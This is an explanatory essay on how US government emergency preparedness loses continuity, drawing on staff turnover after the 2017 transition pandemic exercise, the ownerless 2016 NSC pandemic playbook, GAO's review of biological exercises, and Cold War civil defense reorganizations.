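| Rex Tillerson | Secretary of state | March 2018 |
| David Shulkin | Secretary of veterans affairs | March 2018 |
| Tom Bossert | Homeland security adviser | April 2018 |
| James Mattis | Secretary of defense | End of 2018 |
| John Kelly | Secretary of homeland security, then White House chief of staff | January 2019 |
| Rick Perry | Secretary of energy | December 2019 |

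Andrew Puzder, the nominee for labor secretary, withdrew before the Senate could vote on him, so he was gone almost before he had arrived.

The secretaries of the treasury, commerce, education, transportation and housing were all still in office, as was Stephen Miller, a White House adviser. Mike Pompeo, who had attended the exercise as the future director of the CIA, was now secretary of state. Most of these officials would not run the response to a disease. Alex Azar at the health department, Chad Wolf at homeland security and Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, had all taken office since the exercise, and none of them is on the White House's list of participants. Those who stayed in office had not necessarily absorbed the briefing. Several attendees saw Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, with his eyes closed. His department denied that he had dozed off and said that he took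 many notes and was still using what he had learned.

Politico's two-thirds figure covers only the Trump team's attendees. Fauci attended with the outgoing administration and still held the same job in March 2020. The generals in charge of the Army Corps of Engineers and the National Guard Bureau also attended, and both were still in post when the Corps began turning convention centers into hospitals. Officials across the government therefore retained more knowledge of the exercise than the figure suggests. The knowledge lost was mostly that of people who could give orders to several departments at once.

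### The arithmetic of departures

The two-thirds figure allows a rough estimate of how quickly an administration loses the people who took part in an exercise. The meeting and the article were 38 months apart. If the same proportion of the remaining participants left every month, the share still in the administration after *t* months would be *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is the monthly rate of departure. For one-third to remain after 38 months, *r* must be ln 3 ÷ 38, or about 0.029, which means that just under 2.9 percent of those still there would leave each month. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ *r*, is about 24 months, so half the participants would be gone by the middle of a four-year term and three-quarters by the end.

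Staff turnover is much more likely to disable a response that needs all of its trained people than one that needs just one of them. A response might depend on three participants: one who knows the stockpile, one who can find the money and one who can call the departments together. If each has a one-in-three chance of still being there, and their departures are unrelated, the chance that all three remain is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, while the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. On the same assumptions, an office would have to send eight people to the exercise to be 95 percent sure of keeping at least one who had attended.

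Real departures come at an uneven rate. Well over half of the people on the White House's list had left by January 2019, so the losses came faster at first. Flynn lasted only a few weeks. Others left in bunches. Tillerson, Shulkin, Bossert and Gary Cohn, the president's chief economic adviser, all went within about a month in the spring of 2018, and Mattis, Kelly and the interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, left within days of each other around the following New Year.

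The bunching suggests that departures aren't independent either. New leaders bring their own people, and Bossert and Ziemer both left within weeks of Bolton's arrival. In the extreme case, where three officials always stay or leave together, the chance that all three remain rises from 1 in 27 to 1 in 3, while the chance that at least one remains falls from 70 percent to 1 in 3. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance of success for a plan that needs all three officials and overstates it for a plan that needs only one. The eight people from one office are much less of a safeguard if one new boss can replace them all.

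Dependence on the people who attended sometimes works in the plan's favor, because administrations promote from within. Kelly replaced Priebus as White House chief of staff, and Mick Mulvaney, the first budget director, replaced Kelly. All three had attended the exercise. In March 2020, as the pandemic took hold in the United States, Trump replaced Mulvaney with Mark Meadows, who had been in Congress in 2017 and had not attended. Some people who leave also come back. Marc Short attended, left the White House in 2018, and returned the next year as chief of staff to Vice President Pence, who was leading the coronavirus task force by the time Politico's article appeared.

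Former Obama officials thought that turnover on this scale was one likely reason the administration struggled. Chris Lu, who attended as deputy labor secretary, said that the White House staff and the Cabinet had, by contrast, stayed the same through Obama's first four years. That is an exaggeration, since Obama had three chiefs of staff in his first term. Judging how unusual Trump's turnover was requires the statistical studies, because one meeting isn't enough evidence.

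One participant thought the complaint missed the point of these exercises, which is mainly to get a new administration through its first several months, when the country is unusually vulnerable. By the third or fourth year, the participant argued, an administration should have its own processes and "muscle memory". The exercise holds up fairly well by that standard, since at the constant rate about 84 percent of the participants would still have been around after six months. But officials build muscle memory by handling emergencies together or practicing for them. When they leave, the administration loses some of what it learned in its second year, as well as some of what its predecessors taught it in the first week.

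### Posts that nobody had filled yet

Most of the people in the room were future Cabinet secretaries and senior White House aides. The officials one or two levels down, who keep plans current and run the stockpiles, weren't there because Trump hadn't yet chosen most of them. Nicole Lurie, the assistant health secretary responsible for preparedness, attended for the Obama side. Someone asked her to consider staying on because the work was important, but the next day she heard that the new team had changed its mind. Her successor, Robert Kadlec, took office that August, seven months after the exercise.

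In early January 2021, Christina Condreay of the Partnership for Public Service published a count showing how common such gaps were. The Partnership had identified 50 posts that matter in a pandemic and require Senate confirmation. To find them, it started with the members of the coronavirus task force, Biden's announced health nominees and the posts of participants in the transition exercise, then reviewed more than 400 job descriptions at 22 agencies.

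Only 14 of the 50 posts had a confirmed official within Trump's first 100 days. When the pandemic began in early 2020, 28 did. In between, 20 confirmed officials resigned from these posts.

Obama did little better than Trump early on. He had filled 35 percent of the posts by his hundredth day, including four with officials held over from Bush. By the end of their second years, the two presidents had sent the Senate nominations for almost the same number of these posts, 38 for Trump and 39 for Obama. Yet by the end of Obama's third year, a permanent official had served in all 49 posts that then existed, while Trump reached only 42 over his whole term. A slower Senate explains part of the difference, since it took 99 days on average to confirm Trump's nominees and 71 to confirm Obama's. Obama also had help from the holdovers and from five appointments he made while the Senate was in recess.

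When a post has no confirmed official, an acting official usually does the work. This is often a career employee, who may know the plan better than a newcomer would. Acting officials are more likely to have trouble with duties that need authority, such as winning money for the plan or persuading another department to take part. In early 2020, 22 of the 50 posts had no Senate-confirmed official.

None of the people Politico interviewed argued that one meeting could have dramatically changed the events of 2020. This seems right, mainly because even with perfect attendance and no turnover, the president might not have listened. A former senior Trump official who had attended couldn't say for sure whether word of the pandemic scenario had reached the president-elect, and said that Trump was "never interested in things that might happen". Staff would put time on his schedule for such subjects,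 but the meetings were very brief if they happened at all. The Obama aides also complained that the whole handover had gone badly and that nobody seemed to have read the detailed memos. If so, a three-hour exercise couldn't have made up for it, even if it went well.

### The exercises of 2021 and 2025

It is unclear whether Trump's outgoing staff held an exercise for Joe Biden's team. *Joseph Biden's Effective Presidential Transition* (Kumar, 2021) describes a small White House transition council that included operations staff to set up the "mandatory crisis tabletop exercise", but it doesn't say that the exercise took place. Time was short because the government didn't formally recognize Biden's victory until November 23. The Partnership for Public Service's *The 2020-21 Presidential Transition* (2022) recommends that the White House hold tabletop exercises with the incoming administration.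 This might hint that the exercise didn't take place, or it might simply be a reminder of the law.

Biden's advisers did meet career officials to go over security for the inauguration, according to a statement in the American Presidency Project's archive, but that was a briefing about a threat they already faced. From January 11, one member of the transition also sat in on the real coronavirus task force. Biden's team probably needed the practice less than most, because Monaco, Avril Haines, Suzy George and Cecilia Muñoz all helped run his transition and had taken part in the 2017 exercise as Obama officials. Officials who leave with one president can bring their knowledge back when their party next holds the presidency.

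If the outgoing team did skip the exercise, it risked little. Kumar notes that an administration that fails to cooperate with a transition faces few consequences beyond public disapproval. The duty is also loosely worded, calling for "interagency" exercises without mentioning the president-elect's people, so an outgoing administration could arguably comply by practicing with only its own departments.

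The Biden administration held two exercises before leaving office. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the first was a tabletop in November 2024 to prepare senior career staff to support the new administration. The second, on January 15, 2025, brought current and future Cabinet members to the Situation Room for two hours, and the scenarios included terrorist attacks and avian flu. The White House (2025) named 17 incoming participants, including Linda McMahon, who had attended the 2017 exercise as the future head of the Small Business Administration. Stephen Miller isn't on the 2025 list, but *Biden team stressed Iran threats in departing briefing for Trump team* (Chalfant, 2025) reported that he headed a group that received a separate homeland security briefing.

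The attendance list has no incoming official for the Department of Agriculture, which deals with infected poultry and cattle, even though avian flu was spreading in the United States at the time. Jim O'Neill, the nominee for deputy health secretary, came in place of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Turnover again began quickly. Mike Waltz lost the job of national security adviser at the start of May, less than four months after the exercise, although Marco Rubio, who took over his duties, had also attended.

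Training career staff in November was a sensible precaution against this, because they normally stay. But *The 2024-25 Presidential Transition* (Monti, Blachman and Haddad, 2025) found that the new administration's acting leaders reassigned many senior career executives within days of the 2025 inauguration, some to roles they had neither expected nor prepared for. A legal moratorium bars involuntary reassignments of such executives for 120 days after a new agency head arrives, but agencies don't have to apply it when the head is only acting. It isn't known how many of those reassigned had taken part in the November tabletop. Monti and her colleagues also warn that cuts to the federal workforce have removed a vast amount of the expertise the government will need for the transition after the 2028 election.

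### No second exercise for those who arrive later

The transition council, which a president sets up before an election, must hold these exercises. Its duty doesn't cover officials who arrive later, such as a health secretary who takes office in the second year or a president's third national security adviser. Other rules fill some of the gap by requiring departments to run yearly continuity tests, and GAO's count of biological exercises shows that officials kept practicing between transitions. But a new Cabinet member can miss all of these, and the law on transitions doesn't require anyone to repeat for that person what the first Cabinet heard.

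According to *Senate Report 114-94*, a 2000 law added orientation for the incoming administration's appointees. For the 2020 transition, Congress gave the General Services Administration, the agency that supports transitions, $1 million for this orientation. The Partnership for Public Service wants Congress to consider paying for it in all four years of a term, because new appointees keep arriving. The Partnership suggests covering ethics, budgeting, conflicts of interest, transparency and executive coaching, but doesn't include an emergency exercise.

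## The 2016 pandemic playbook and the lessons nobody tracked

Before the January 2017 exercise, National Security Council (NSC) staff had already written a guide to managing a pandemic, the *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016). *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook* (Diamond and Toosi, 2020) reported that career civil servants and political appointees worked on it throughout 2016. They knew that governments had mishandled the start of the 2014 Ebola epidemic and wanted the next response to go better. One contributor, quoted in KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020), said the aim was to avoid "piecemeal thinking". The 69-page document was marked "Not for Public Distribution", and Politico published it in March 2020.

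### How the playbook works

The core of the playbook is two sets of tables, one for outbreaks in other countries and one for threats to the United States. Each table lists questions to ask about an outbreak, the departments that should be able to answer them, and the decisions that follow, usually with the committee or department that should make them. The committees belong to the NSC system. Specialists from the departments meet at the lowest level, deputy heads meet as the Deputies Committee, and department heads meet as the Principals Committee.

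The threat level determines which table officials should use. In the domestic tables, the threat is "elevated" as soon as one person anywhere in the world has a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It becomes "credible" when there are several confirmed cases, or when officials see a significant potential for a public health emergency. The next levels are the stages of an actual emergency, which can begin when a new virus spreads efficiently from person to person. These thresholds are deliberately low, on the assumption that decision-makers would have to act on incomplete information. The playbook lists novel coronaviruses among the pathogens that should cause concern, so it clearly applied to COVID-19.

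One of the decisions is whether the health secretary should declare a public health emergency, which frees some money and relaxes some rules for up to 90 days at a time. Under the domestic tables, officials would reach it like this:

1. Laboratories confirm several human cases of a dangerous new virus somewhere in the world, and the threat level rises to credible.
2. The departments confer under a standing protocol for biological incidents.
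3. HHS and the Department of Agriculture estimate how fast the virus is spreading and how far to trust the case counts. Along with the Pentagon, they also report on vaccines and treatments. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security judge whether local authorities will need help.
4. An interagency committee recommends whether to monitor the outbreak, investigate further or offer technical help, and officials work out where the money would come from.
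5. Officials consider the declaration. If they favor it, they list what it would be used for. If they don't, they write down what would change their minds.

A note beside this table warns that the threat could easily need review by the deputies or more senior officials. The last step is probably the most useful, because officials who decide to wait must also decide what they are waiting for.

In 2020 the government made this decision fairly quickly. The first reports from Wuhan came on December 31, 2019, and HHS declared an emergency on January 31. Critics focused on supplies. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020), summarizing Politico's findings on March 26, said that under the playbook the government should have begun collecting masks and gloves at least two months earlier. That reading is reasonable because the playbook lists buying protective equipment among the decisions for the first stage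 of an emergency, and an appendix includes the question of whether health workers have enough of it. But the playbook doesn't specify how much to buy or when to order it. Officials who followed it would have had to discuss masks by about the end of January, but they could still have decided to buy too few.

The playbook also includes worked examples that show how hard it is to recognize a trigger. In a completed form for Ebola in West Africa in March 2014, the overall assessment is "Monitor", because earlier outbreaks had stayed small and experts were already in the field. Another form describes the situation after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency, with the disease in three countries, and the assessment still begins with "Monitor". Both forms record what sensible people believed at the time, and they show that officials can give reassuring answers even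 to good questions.

### Nobody to look after it

The 2016 pandemic playbook assigns tasks to nearly every relevant department but names nobody to maintain it. Unlike a federal continuity plan, it also has no schedule for updates.

The playbook comes closest to requiring exercises in a short section called "Exercising the Playbook", which says departments "should be regularly convened" to review threats and plans, and to schedule exercises. The section doesn't say who should convene them, which is the same fault as in FEMA's example of a bad sentence. Elsewhere the playbook makes the NSC staff responsible for providing a forum and recommending improvements to the government's response system. An energetic senior director could have read this as a duty to keep the playbook current, but no instruction required it.

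The playbook only partly covers an owner's other duties. Departments watch for outbreaks through their "usual systems". Several notes recommend working out the budget early and asking Congress for extra money if necessary. The instructions for bringing people together are the most complete, which makes sense because NSC staff wrote the playbook.

The playbook allowed for a new president reorganizing the NSC. Its opening pages assign decisions to the committee process that Obama's directive had set up, "or its successor". When Trump replaced that directive with his own, the decisions passed to his committees without anyone having to edit the text. Every recent president has had some version of a deputies' and a principals' committee, so this wording keeps decisions assigned. It can't do the same for upkeep, which depended on whichever small office cared about the subject.

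Other parts of the playbook were more vulnerable to reorganization. Staff are supposed to coordinate border screening with "#TRANSBORDER" and evidence of a deliberate attack with "#CT" and "#WMD-T". These appear to be internal labels for NSC directorates, and the directorate for terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction was one of the three that the White House merged in 2018. A newcomer using the playbook in 2020 might have had to ask a former staff member whom to call.

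### From the 2017 briefing to March 2020

At first the pandemic directorate kept the playbook, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*. Officials briefed the Trump administration on it in 2017, and Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, was enthusiastic about using it as part of a broader pandemic strategy. But the administration never fully adopted it. Bossert left in April 2018, and soon afterwards the directorate ceased to be a separate unit. According to one description, which Mediaite's *Trump WH Reportedly Ignored Obama-Era NSC 'Playbook' for Pandemic Response* put in its headline, the document "was thrown onto a shelf".

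When Politico asked about the playbook in March 2020, an NSC official said that the staff knew of it but considered it "quite dated", and that newer policies had replaced it. The official called the plan then in use "a better fit, more detailed" and said it drew on lessons from both the playbook and the latest Ebola epidemic. Diamond and Toosi could not establish whether the administration had overlooked the playbook or deliberately chosen something else. Someone evidently still had a copy, but the playbook had lost the owner who would have taken it to a meeting in January.

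### The plans that replaced it

The official's reply is worth taking seriously because the departments had written newer plans. The table draws on GAO's 2021 report, which describes how those plans fit together.

| Plan | What it is for | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|
| NSC playbook, 2016 | Questions and decisions for White House committees in a dangerous outbreak | Nobody named |
| Biological Incident Annex, 2017 | Which department leads in a biological incident, and with what powers and money | FEMA decides when to revise it, with other departments contributing |
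| Pandemic Crisis Action Plan (PanCAP), 2018 | Applying the annex to viruses that could cause a pandemic | Departments revise it jointly; the previous version dated from 2013 |
| National Biodefense Strategy, 2018 | Long-term goals for all biological threats | A committee of department heads, until 2022 |
| PanCAP Adapted, March 13, 2020 | The response to COVID-19 | Departments wrote it during the response |

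The newer plans were better maintained. FEMA officials told GAO that they typically review the annexes every two or three years, although nine years passed between the 2008 and 2017 versions of the biological annex. The 2017 revision added lessons from the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika. The playbook's domestic half was based on that annex and an earlier PanCAP, so parts of the playbook were out of date once the departments rewrote both. A defender of the administration could fairly say that it was following the plans that had owners and ignoring the playbook, which had none.

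But the annex and the PanCAP mainly describe how departments should organize a federal response, while the playbook was for White House officials who had to decide, in the first weeks of an outbreak, how seriously to take it and which committee should meet. The biodefense strategy set much more general goals and was not intended as a list of steps to take on a given day.

The timing also weakens the official's answer. "The plan we are executing now" was probably the adapted PanCAP, which came out more than ten weeks after the first reports from Wuhan. It added the White House task force and arrangements for either HHS or FEMA to lead. It relied on states requesting supplies from the national stockpile, but demand soon exceeded what the stockpile held. During January and most of February, officials had only the 2018 version and whatever else they could find. Officials at two agencies told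 GAO they had used the 2005 National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza for direction at the start of the response, because nothing had superseded it. Their use of a 2005 strategy suggests that the 2016 playbook wasn't too old to consult.

### Crimson Contagion

The newer plans also had the advantage that officials had practiced using them. From August 13 to 16, 2019, HHS ran the main exercise in a series called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, a new strain of H7N9 bird flu emerged in China and spread from person to person around the world and across the United States, sickening and killing many people. The exercise was functional, meaning that participants carried out their roles as they would in a real emergency instead of only talking them through. Federal agencies and states used it to test the assumptions in the annex and the 2018 PanCAP.

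The exercise exposed serious faults. Participants were confused about who was leading various parts of the response. The after-action report traced this to the plans, which didn't adequately explain how the government would organize itself when HHS was in charge. It also found that the laws and policies giving HHS the lead in a flu pandemic were insufficient and often conflicted with one another. States were unsure where to send requests for information and supplies. The report warned that the supply chain might not meet the demand for protective equipment and ventilators in a global pandemic.

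Much of this happened again within months. In early 2020, when the first flight bringing Americans home from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, parts of HHS were unsure which agency was in charge. Participants in past exercises had assumed that FEMA would not lead, because the main disaster law doesn't explicitly count a flu pandemic as a major disaster. But FEMA took over from HHS in March 2020. Officials in two states told GAO that their exercises hadn't prepared them for FEMA to have such a large role.

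HHS officials said they couldn't act on the findings because they were busy responding to COVID-19, and FEMA officials gave a similar explanation. KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities* has a more critical headline, which adds that "little was done to correct flaws". Both accounts are fair. Only four and a half months separated the end of the exercise from the first reports out of Wuhan, too little time to rewrite federal disaster law or rebuild the mask industry. A one-page decision on who would lead, and when FEMA would take over, seems more achievable. The findings did eventually get an owner, since by 2021 FEMA and its partners were using them to revise the annex.

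### Ten years of exercises

If the confusion over leadership had been a new discovery in August 2019, bad luck would explain most of this. GAO's study suggests that it was an old problem. The 74 exercises that the auditors counted between 2009 and 2019 each involved at least one of four departments (Homeland Security, Defense, HHS and Agriculture) and another federal agency, and there were at least three in every year. The smallest they mention had two federal agencies and one state, and the largest had 18 agencies and 12 states. For 71 of them the auditors could identify the scenario:

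| Scenario | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Deliberate attack on people | 24 |
| Natural influenza | 22 |
| Other natural human disease | 13 |
| Animal or plant disease | 12 |

So the government was practicing regularly, for natural outbreaks as well as terrorism. But it had trouble keeping the results. GAO could get after-action reports or other detailed documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises. For the rest, agencies said that nobody had written a report, that they could find no record of one, or that another body, which they couldn't identify, controlled its release.

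The auditors then read 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from the real responses to the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika. The reports contained 507 findings. Of the 225 that involved more than one department, 70 were strengths and 155 were things to improve. Of those 155, 54 concerned coordinating operations and resources, 52 managing information, and 22 plans and exercises. GAO chose the 19 reports by judgment, so these proportions may not hold for all 74 exercises. Still, the same complaints recur across the decade. A 2010 anthrax exercise found that states and cities didn't know what information federal agencies needed from them. Nine years later, Crimson Contagion found that states were unsure how to report to the same agencies.

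Comparing the reports could also have shown which skills were rarely or never practiced. Among 28 exercises with a record of the skills tested, none covered supply chain security, and only four individual exercises and one series covered logistics. Supplies then became one of the worst problems of 2020. One person with a spreadsheet could have noticed the gap if they had been able to obtain the reports.

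Each department was responsible for correcting its own faults, and FEMA reviewed the reports that came through its national exercise program, which didn't cover every exercise. No one was responsible for making sure that shared problems got fixed, and the departments had no joint process for doing it. In February 2009, GAO had recommended a similar process for diseases that pass between animals and people, but it later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

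Officials at the Department of Homeland Security said that exercises tend to build on each other, because planners take up gaps that the previous exercise exposed, and that preparedness had steadily improved as a result. They also thought that employees who stay through several administrations can carry lessons forward. This informal system probably works for people who run exercises for a living, but it works less well for problems that several departments share. The same officials acknowledged that effort loses continuity when a new administration sets its own priorities. Two public health associations told GAO that lessons do not pass from one administration to the next.

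### What happened to GAO's recommendations

GAO made 16 recommendations, the same four to each of the four departments. It asked them to define the abilities needed for a major biological incident, agree on which of them to practice, report the results in a consistent way, and routinely study those results for recurring problems and their causes. The fourth recommendation also called for naming the agencies responsible for fixing the problems. Three departments agreed. The Pentagon agreed in part, because it doubted that the defense secretary should collect the views of states and hospitals or set reporting standards for them.

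All of this work was to go through the Biodefense Steering Committee, which the health secretary chaired, and the Biodefense Coordination Team, its working-level staff. Trump had created both by memorandum in September 2018, a few months after the pandemic directorate was merged. GAO's draft had sent the recommendations through the team, but at the departments' request the final version sent them through the committee so that department heads would direct the work.

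A year later, the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy abolished both bodies without passing on their duties, and GAO closed all 16 recommendations as no longer valid. GAO noted that the departments no longer had the authority to carry them out because the White House now led the effort.

Reorganization caused this loss, and turnover had little to do with it. The four departments still existed, they had accepted the recommendations at least in part, and many of the career officials who knew the exercises were presumably still in their jobs. But the departments had lost the body through which they were supposed to work together, and with it the authority to do so. The Biden administration was responsible, and its officials plainly cared about pandemics, since it had restored the pandemic directorate on its first day. A plan or a task can therefore lose its owner in a reorganization even when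 the people in charge care about the subject.

There was also a good argument for putting the White House in charge, because GAO had found in February 2020 that the old arrangement lacked clear rules for making joint decisions or enforcing them. The mistake was moving the leadership without the list of unfinished work. White House staff may have compared exercise results informally after 2022, and GAO said it would keep monitoring through a separate review of the new strategy. But no office was required to compare the results, and by mid-2025 the White House had hardly any pandemic staff left to do so.

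### The playbook that OPPR left behind

The playbook that OPPR handed to the NSC in 2025 had been a large part of the office's work under Biden, according to NOTUS. The NSC's small biosecurity team was the obvious team to take it over, but it was losing its staff too. For most of the following year, the NSC probably kept the playbook but did little else with it.

Most of what is known about the playbook's use since then comes from the former official, who believed the staff had taken it out again and expected Brenner and Idowu to use it. The White House's statement to NOTUS didn't mention a playbook. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national biodefense strategies. Brenner now runs the FDA, so Idowu is the person most likely to know what the playbook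 contains.

Outsiders can't yet check whether the later version names someone to maintain it, which would correct the main fault of the 2016 version. American Oversight requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the act doesn't apply to the National Security Council. The group may be able to get it only if another agency kept a copy.

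## American civil defense agencies, 1950 to 1979

The offices that wrote the pandemic plans were small and cheap to run, while civil defense, the protection of civilians against enemy attack, had its own warehouses, warning network and regional offices. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history written for FEMA, lists seven times that civil defense moved to a different agency or superior between 1949 and 1979. The table begins with the first permanent agency and also shows who handled related emergency planning, such as how to keep the economy running in a war.

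| From | Civil defense | Other emergency planning |
|---|---|---|
| December 1950 | Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) | Office of Defense Mobilization |
| July 1958 | Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization (OCDM), in the Executive Office of the President | OCDM |
| July 1961 | Office of Civil Defense, under the defense secretary | Office of Emergency Planning, in the Executive Office |
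| 1964 | Office of Civil Defense, under the Army secretary | Office of Emergency Planning |
| May 1972 | Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, under the defense secretary | The same planning office, now called the Office of Emergency Preparedness |
| July 1973 | Defense Civil Preparedness Agency | General Services Administration and the housing department |
| July 1979 | FEMA | FEMA |

### The merger of 1958 and the split of 1961

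By the mid-1950s the Federal Civil Defense Administration and the Office of Defense Mobilization were both planning for the aftermath of a nuclear attack. The mobilization office was supposed to organize the wartime economy, but that work had led it to protect vital factories, estimate bomb damage and plan the recovery. The two agencies agreed on a division of the work in January 1956 and signed another memorandum the next year, but their duties still overlapped. President Eisenhower merged them in July 1958. He also had the legal authority for civil defense transferred to himself so that he could assign duties to the most suitable department as weapons changed.

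Senators worried that civil defense would rank low inside the new office. William Finan of the Bureau of the Budget replied that the director himself would be responsible for it, and that giving it a separate, subordinate "home" would downgrade it. Tim Morrison made a similar case sixty years later for combining the White House biodefense directorates. A House subcommittee under Chet Holifield supported the merger with some misgivings. In its experience, delegating such duties was a way to avoid responsibility or burdened departments with tasks they couldn't manage.

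The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization (OCDM) planned to give emergency duties to 33 departments and agencies, but by mid-1961 it had issued orders to only 14. Another 16 orders were awaiting approval, and three were still drafts, including the one for the Defense Department. Frank Ellis, who took over OCDM that year, told President Kennedy that the agencies felt they were doing OCDM a favor. Congress had also resisted funding the work, first when the agencies requested money in their own budgets and then when OCDM requested it for all of them.

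Kennedy divided the work again in July 1961. He made the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, responsible for fallout shelters, the warning system, radiation monitoring and emergency help to the states after an attack. He reasoned that the Pentagon had the resources to build a serious program quickly. Ellis had wanted to keep some of these functions, but McNamara insisted on taking all of them or none, and he prevailed. What remained of OCDM became the Office of Emergency Planning, a small staff that advised the president, coordinated the departments and planned for the survival of the government.

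The split made it less clear who would provide medical care after an attack. McNamara's emergency help to the states included health, but Kennedy kept some functions concerning the national medical stockpile. Ellis had proposed that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the predecessor of HHS, maintain that stockpile. The department's Public Health Service took over the government's emergency hospitals in 1961. A governor who needed one of these hospitals opened might therefore have had to deal with the Pentagon, the health department and the White House.

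### The packaged disaster hospitals

A packaged disaster hospital was a hospital stored in crates and based on the military's mobile hospitals. It had 200 beds, according to Dave's Cold War Canada, an enthusiast's website. Periscope Film, an archive of historical footage, describes a set that weighed about 45,000 pounds and filled 7,500 cubic feet of storage. It contained a pharmacy, X-ray and surgical equipment, and its own water and electrical supplies. The designers first meant it to run for a few days, but later extended this to 30 days because survivors might be unable to travel far and the transport system would be damaged.

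The FCDA acquired 1,800 of these hospitals between 1953 and 1957, and the Public Health Service bought 750 more after it took over. The total was 2,550 hospitals, or about 510,000 beds if each had 200. Around 1960, OCDM counted roughly 1,400 already in position around the country. The rest of the first 1,800 were presumably still in depots.

The 1961 transfer did no visible harm to the packaged disaster hospital program, which still had an owner that bought supplies and updated the instructions. The new agency, the U.S. Public Health Service, even bought too much, according to the General Accounting Office's report to Congress, *Excessive procurement of equipment and supplies for packaged disaster hospitals*. In 1966, the service's Division of Health Mobilization issued *Establishing the packaged disaster hospital*, a revised edition of a 50-page manual.

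The crated hospitals needed an owner because they were not much use by themselves. Assembling one took 120 person-hours, or six hours for twenty people who knew how. Someone also had to find the doctors and nurses, and replace drugs and intravenous fluids as they expired.

It is unclear when the federal government stopped paying to maintain the hospitals, but at least one stayed in storage long after the agency that bought the first of them ceased to exist. The Columbia Gorge News reported that it had been in a warehouse at the county public works compound in Hood River since the 1960s. The crates still held cots, litters, surgical equipment and water tanks when an undersheriff, Dwayne Troxel, was making an inventory of them before a medical charity trucked them to Portland.

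The county had taken good care of the hospital, but the FCDA had closed in 1958, and the person counting the crates worked for the sheriff. We can't infer from this one hospital how the other 2,500 or so fared, and the charity may well have found a better use for it than storing it in case of nuclear war.

The government later started building a similar reserve. *Feds envision temporary medical station network* describes the first four emergency stations, which HHS built in the early 2000s. Each could hold about 250 beds and was designed to go inside a building such as a school or gymnasium. HHS hoped to place stations in every emergency region eventually, if it could get the money.

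### Cuts made on purpose

Reorganization explains only a small part of the decline of civil defense. Yoshpe, who advocated a stronger program, called the constant reorganizations an impediment, but thought the difficulty of planning to survive a nuclear war and the weak support from presidents, Congress and the public mattered far more.

The budgets support his view. Congress had recently been giving civil defense about $50 million a year, and Kennedy's reorganization came with an extra $207.6 million for fiscal 1962. By fiscal 1969 the appropriation had fallen to $60.5 million, even though the Office of Civil Defense had been fairly stable in those years, keeping its name and moving only once, from the defense secretary to the Army secretary.

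Those who cut the budgets had serious arguments. Shelters strong enough to survive the blast of a hydrogen bomb were too expensive to build. Evacuating a city took hours or days, and missiles would reduce the warning to minutes. The program's leaders also changed their preferred approach. Millard Caldwell, the first head of the FCDA, wanted shelters, but Congress refused to pay for them. His successor, Val Peterson, preferred evacuation until he learned more about fallout. He then asked for shelters too, and Eisenhower turned him down. In 1960 several senior officers told Congress they were reluctant to see $20 billion go to a national shelter program. Senator Stephen Young of Ohio repeatedly called the program a "boondoggle".

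These decisions may have been wrong, as Yoshpe thought. But when leaders reject a plan because they doubt it will work, they have abandoned it, which is different from the plan losing its owner, and assigning it to a better office wouldn't have helped much.

The shelter program of the 1970s is harder to classify, because the government kept the plans but let the means of carrying them out deteriorate. The Defense Civil Preparedness Agency planned to wait for an international crisis before marking and stocking shelters, training their managers and teaching people to measure radiation. Trump relied on a similar assumption in 2020, when he said the government could get people back quickly. John Davis, the agency's director, told a House panel in 1976 that depending on such a last-minute effort "is not a high-confidence approach".

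According to Yoshpe, existing fallout shelters could once have saved about 30 million people in a large attack, beyond those who would survive with no civil defense. By about 1980, that number had dropped to little more than eight million. Restoring it to 30 million would have taken roughly a year of intensive work and between $1 billion and $2 billion. The shelter plan still had an office and a written text, but it lacked the funding that a plan's owner is supposed to secure.

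### The break-up of 1973

A clearer case of loss through reorganization came in mid-1973, when President Nixon abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies, took over the office's civil defense policy work and its planning for resource shortages and the continuity of government. Responsibility for disaster relief went to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and some work on oil imports went to the Treasury. The White House said it wanted a smaller Executive Office and stronger departments.

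Each assignment had some logic. Fred Malek, a White House budget official, told Congress that the housing department was a natural place for disaster relief because most disasters create housing problems. Some legislators preferred the Pentagon's civil defense agency, which already worked on disasters with state and local officials. Malek answered that a civilian agency should do this work.

Nixon's plan reassigned the office's main programs but not its authority over other departments. A congressional committee under Senator William Proxmire examined the results in 1976 and found that the old office had controlled the emergency budgets of several departments, and that its director had spoken for civilian preparedness on the National Security Council. After the break-up, nobody did either. The heads of the successor offices also had less standing when they asked for money or sought another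 department's cooperation. The committee called the new arrangement "A Body Without a Head". The work lost when the White House closed the two biodefense committees in 2022 was also work that several departments shared.

The committee also accused Nixon of disbanding the office to make the White House staff look smaller and because its director had predicted energy shortages before the 1972 election. The first motive is an unfriendly version of the reason Nixon's officials gave. The second is more doubtful, since it comes from a committee whose chairman belonged to the opposing party.

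### FEMA as a remedy

State officials complained about the 1973 arrangement because most states had put their emergency work in a single office, which now had to deal with three federal agencies, each with its own regional branches. Forty-three governors told Congress that this fragmentation was a problem for them. President Carter was sympathetic because, as governor of Georgia, he had been one of the first to combine these functions.

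In June 1978 President Carter proposed merging three federal preparedness and disaster agencies into a new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which would also take over federal insurance and fire prevention programs. His main argument was that the same warning system or evacuation plan can serve for a flood or a nuclear attack. A single agency would also give the states one place to call. He expected the merger to save $10 million to $15 million a year and cut about 300 jobs.

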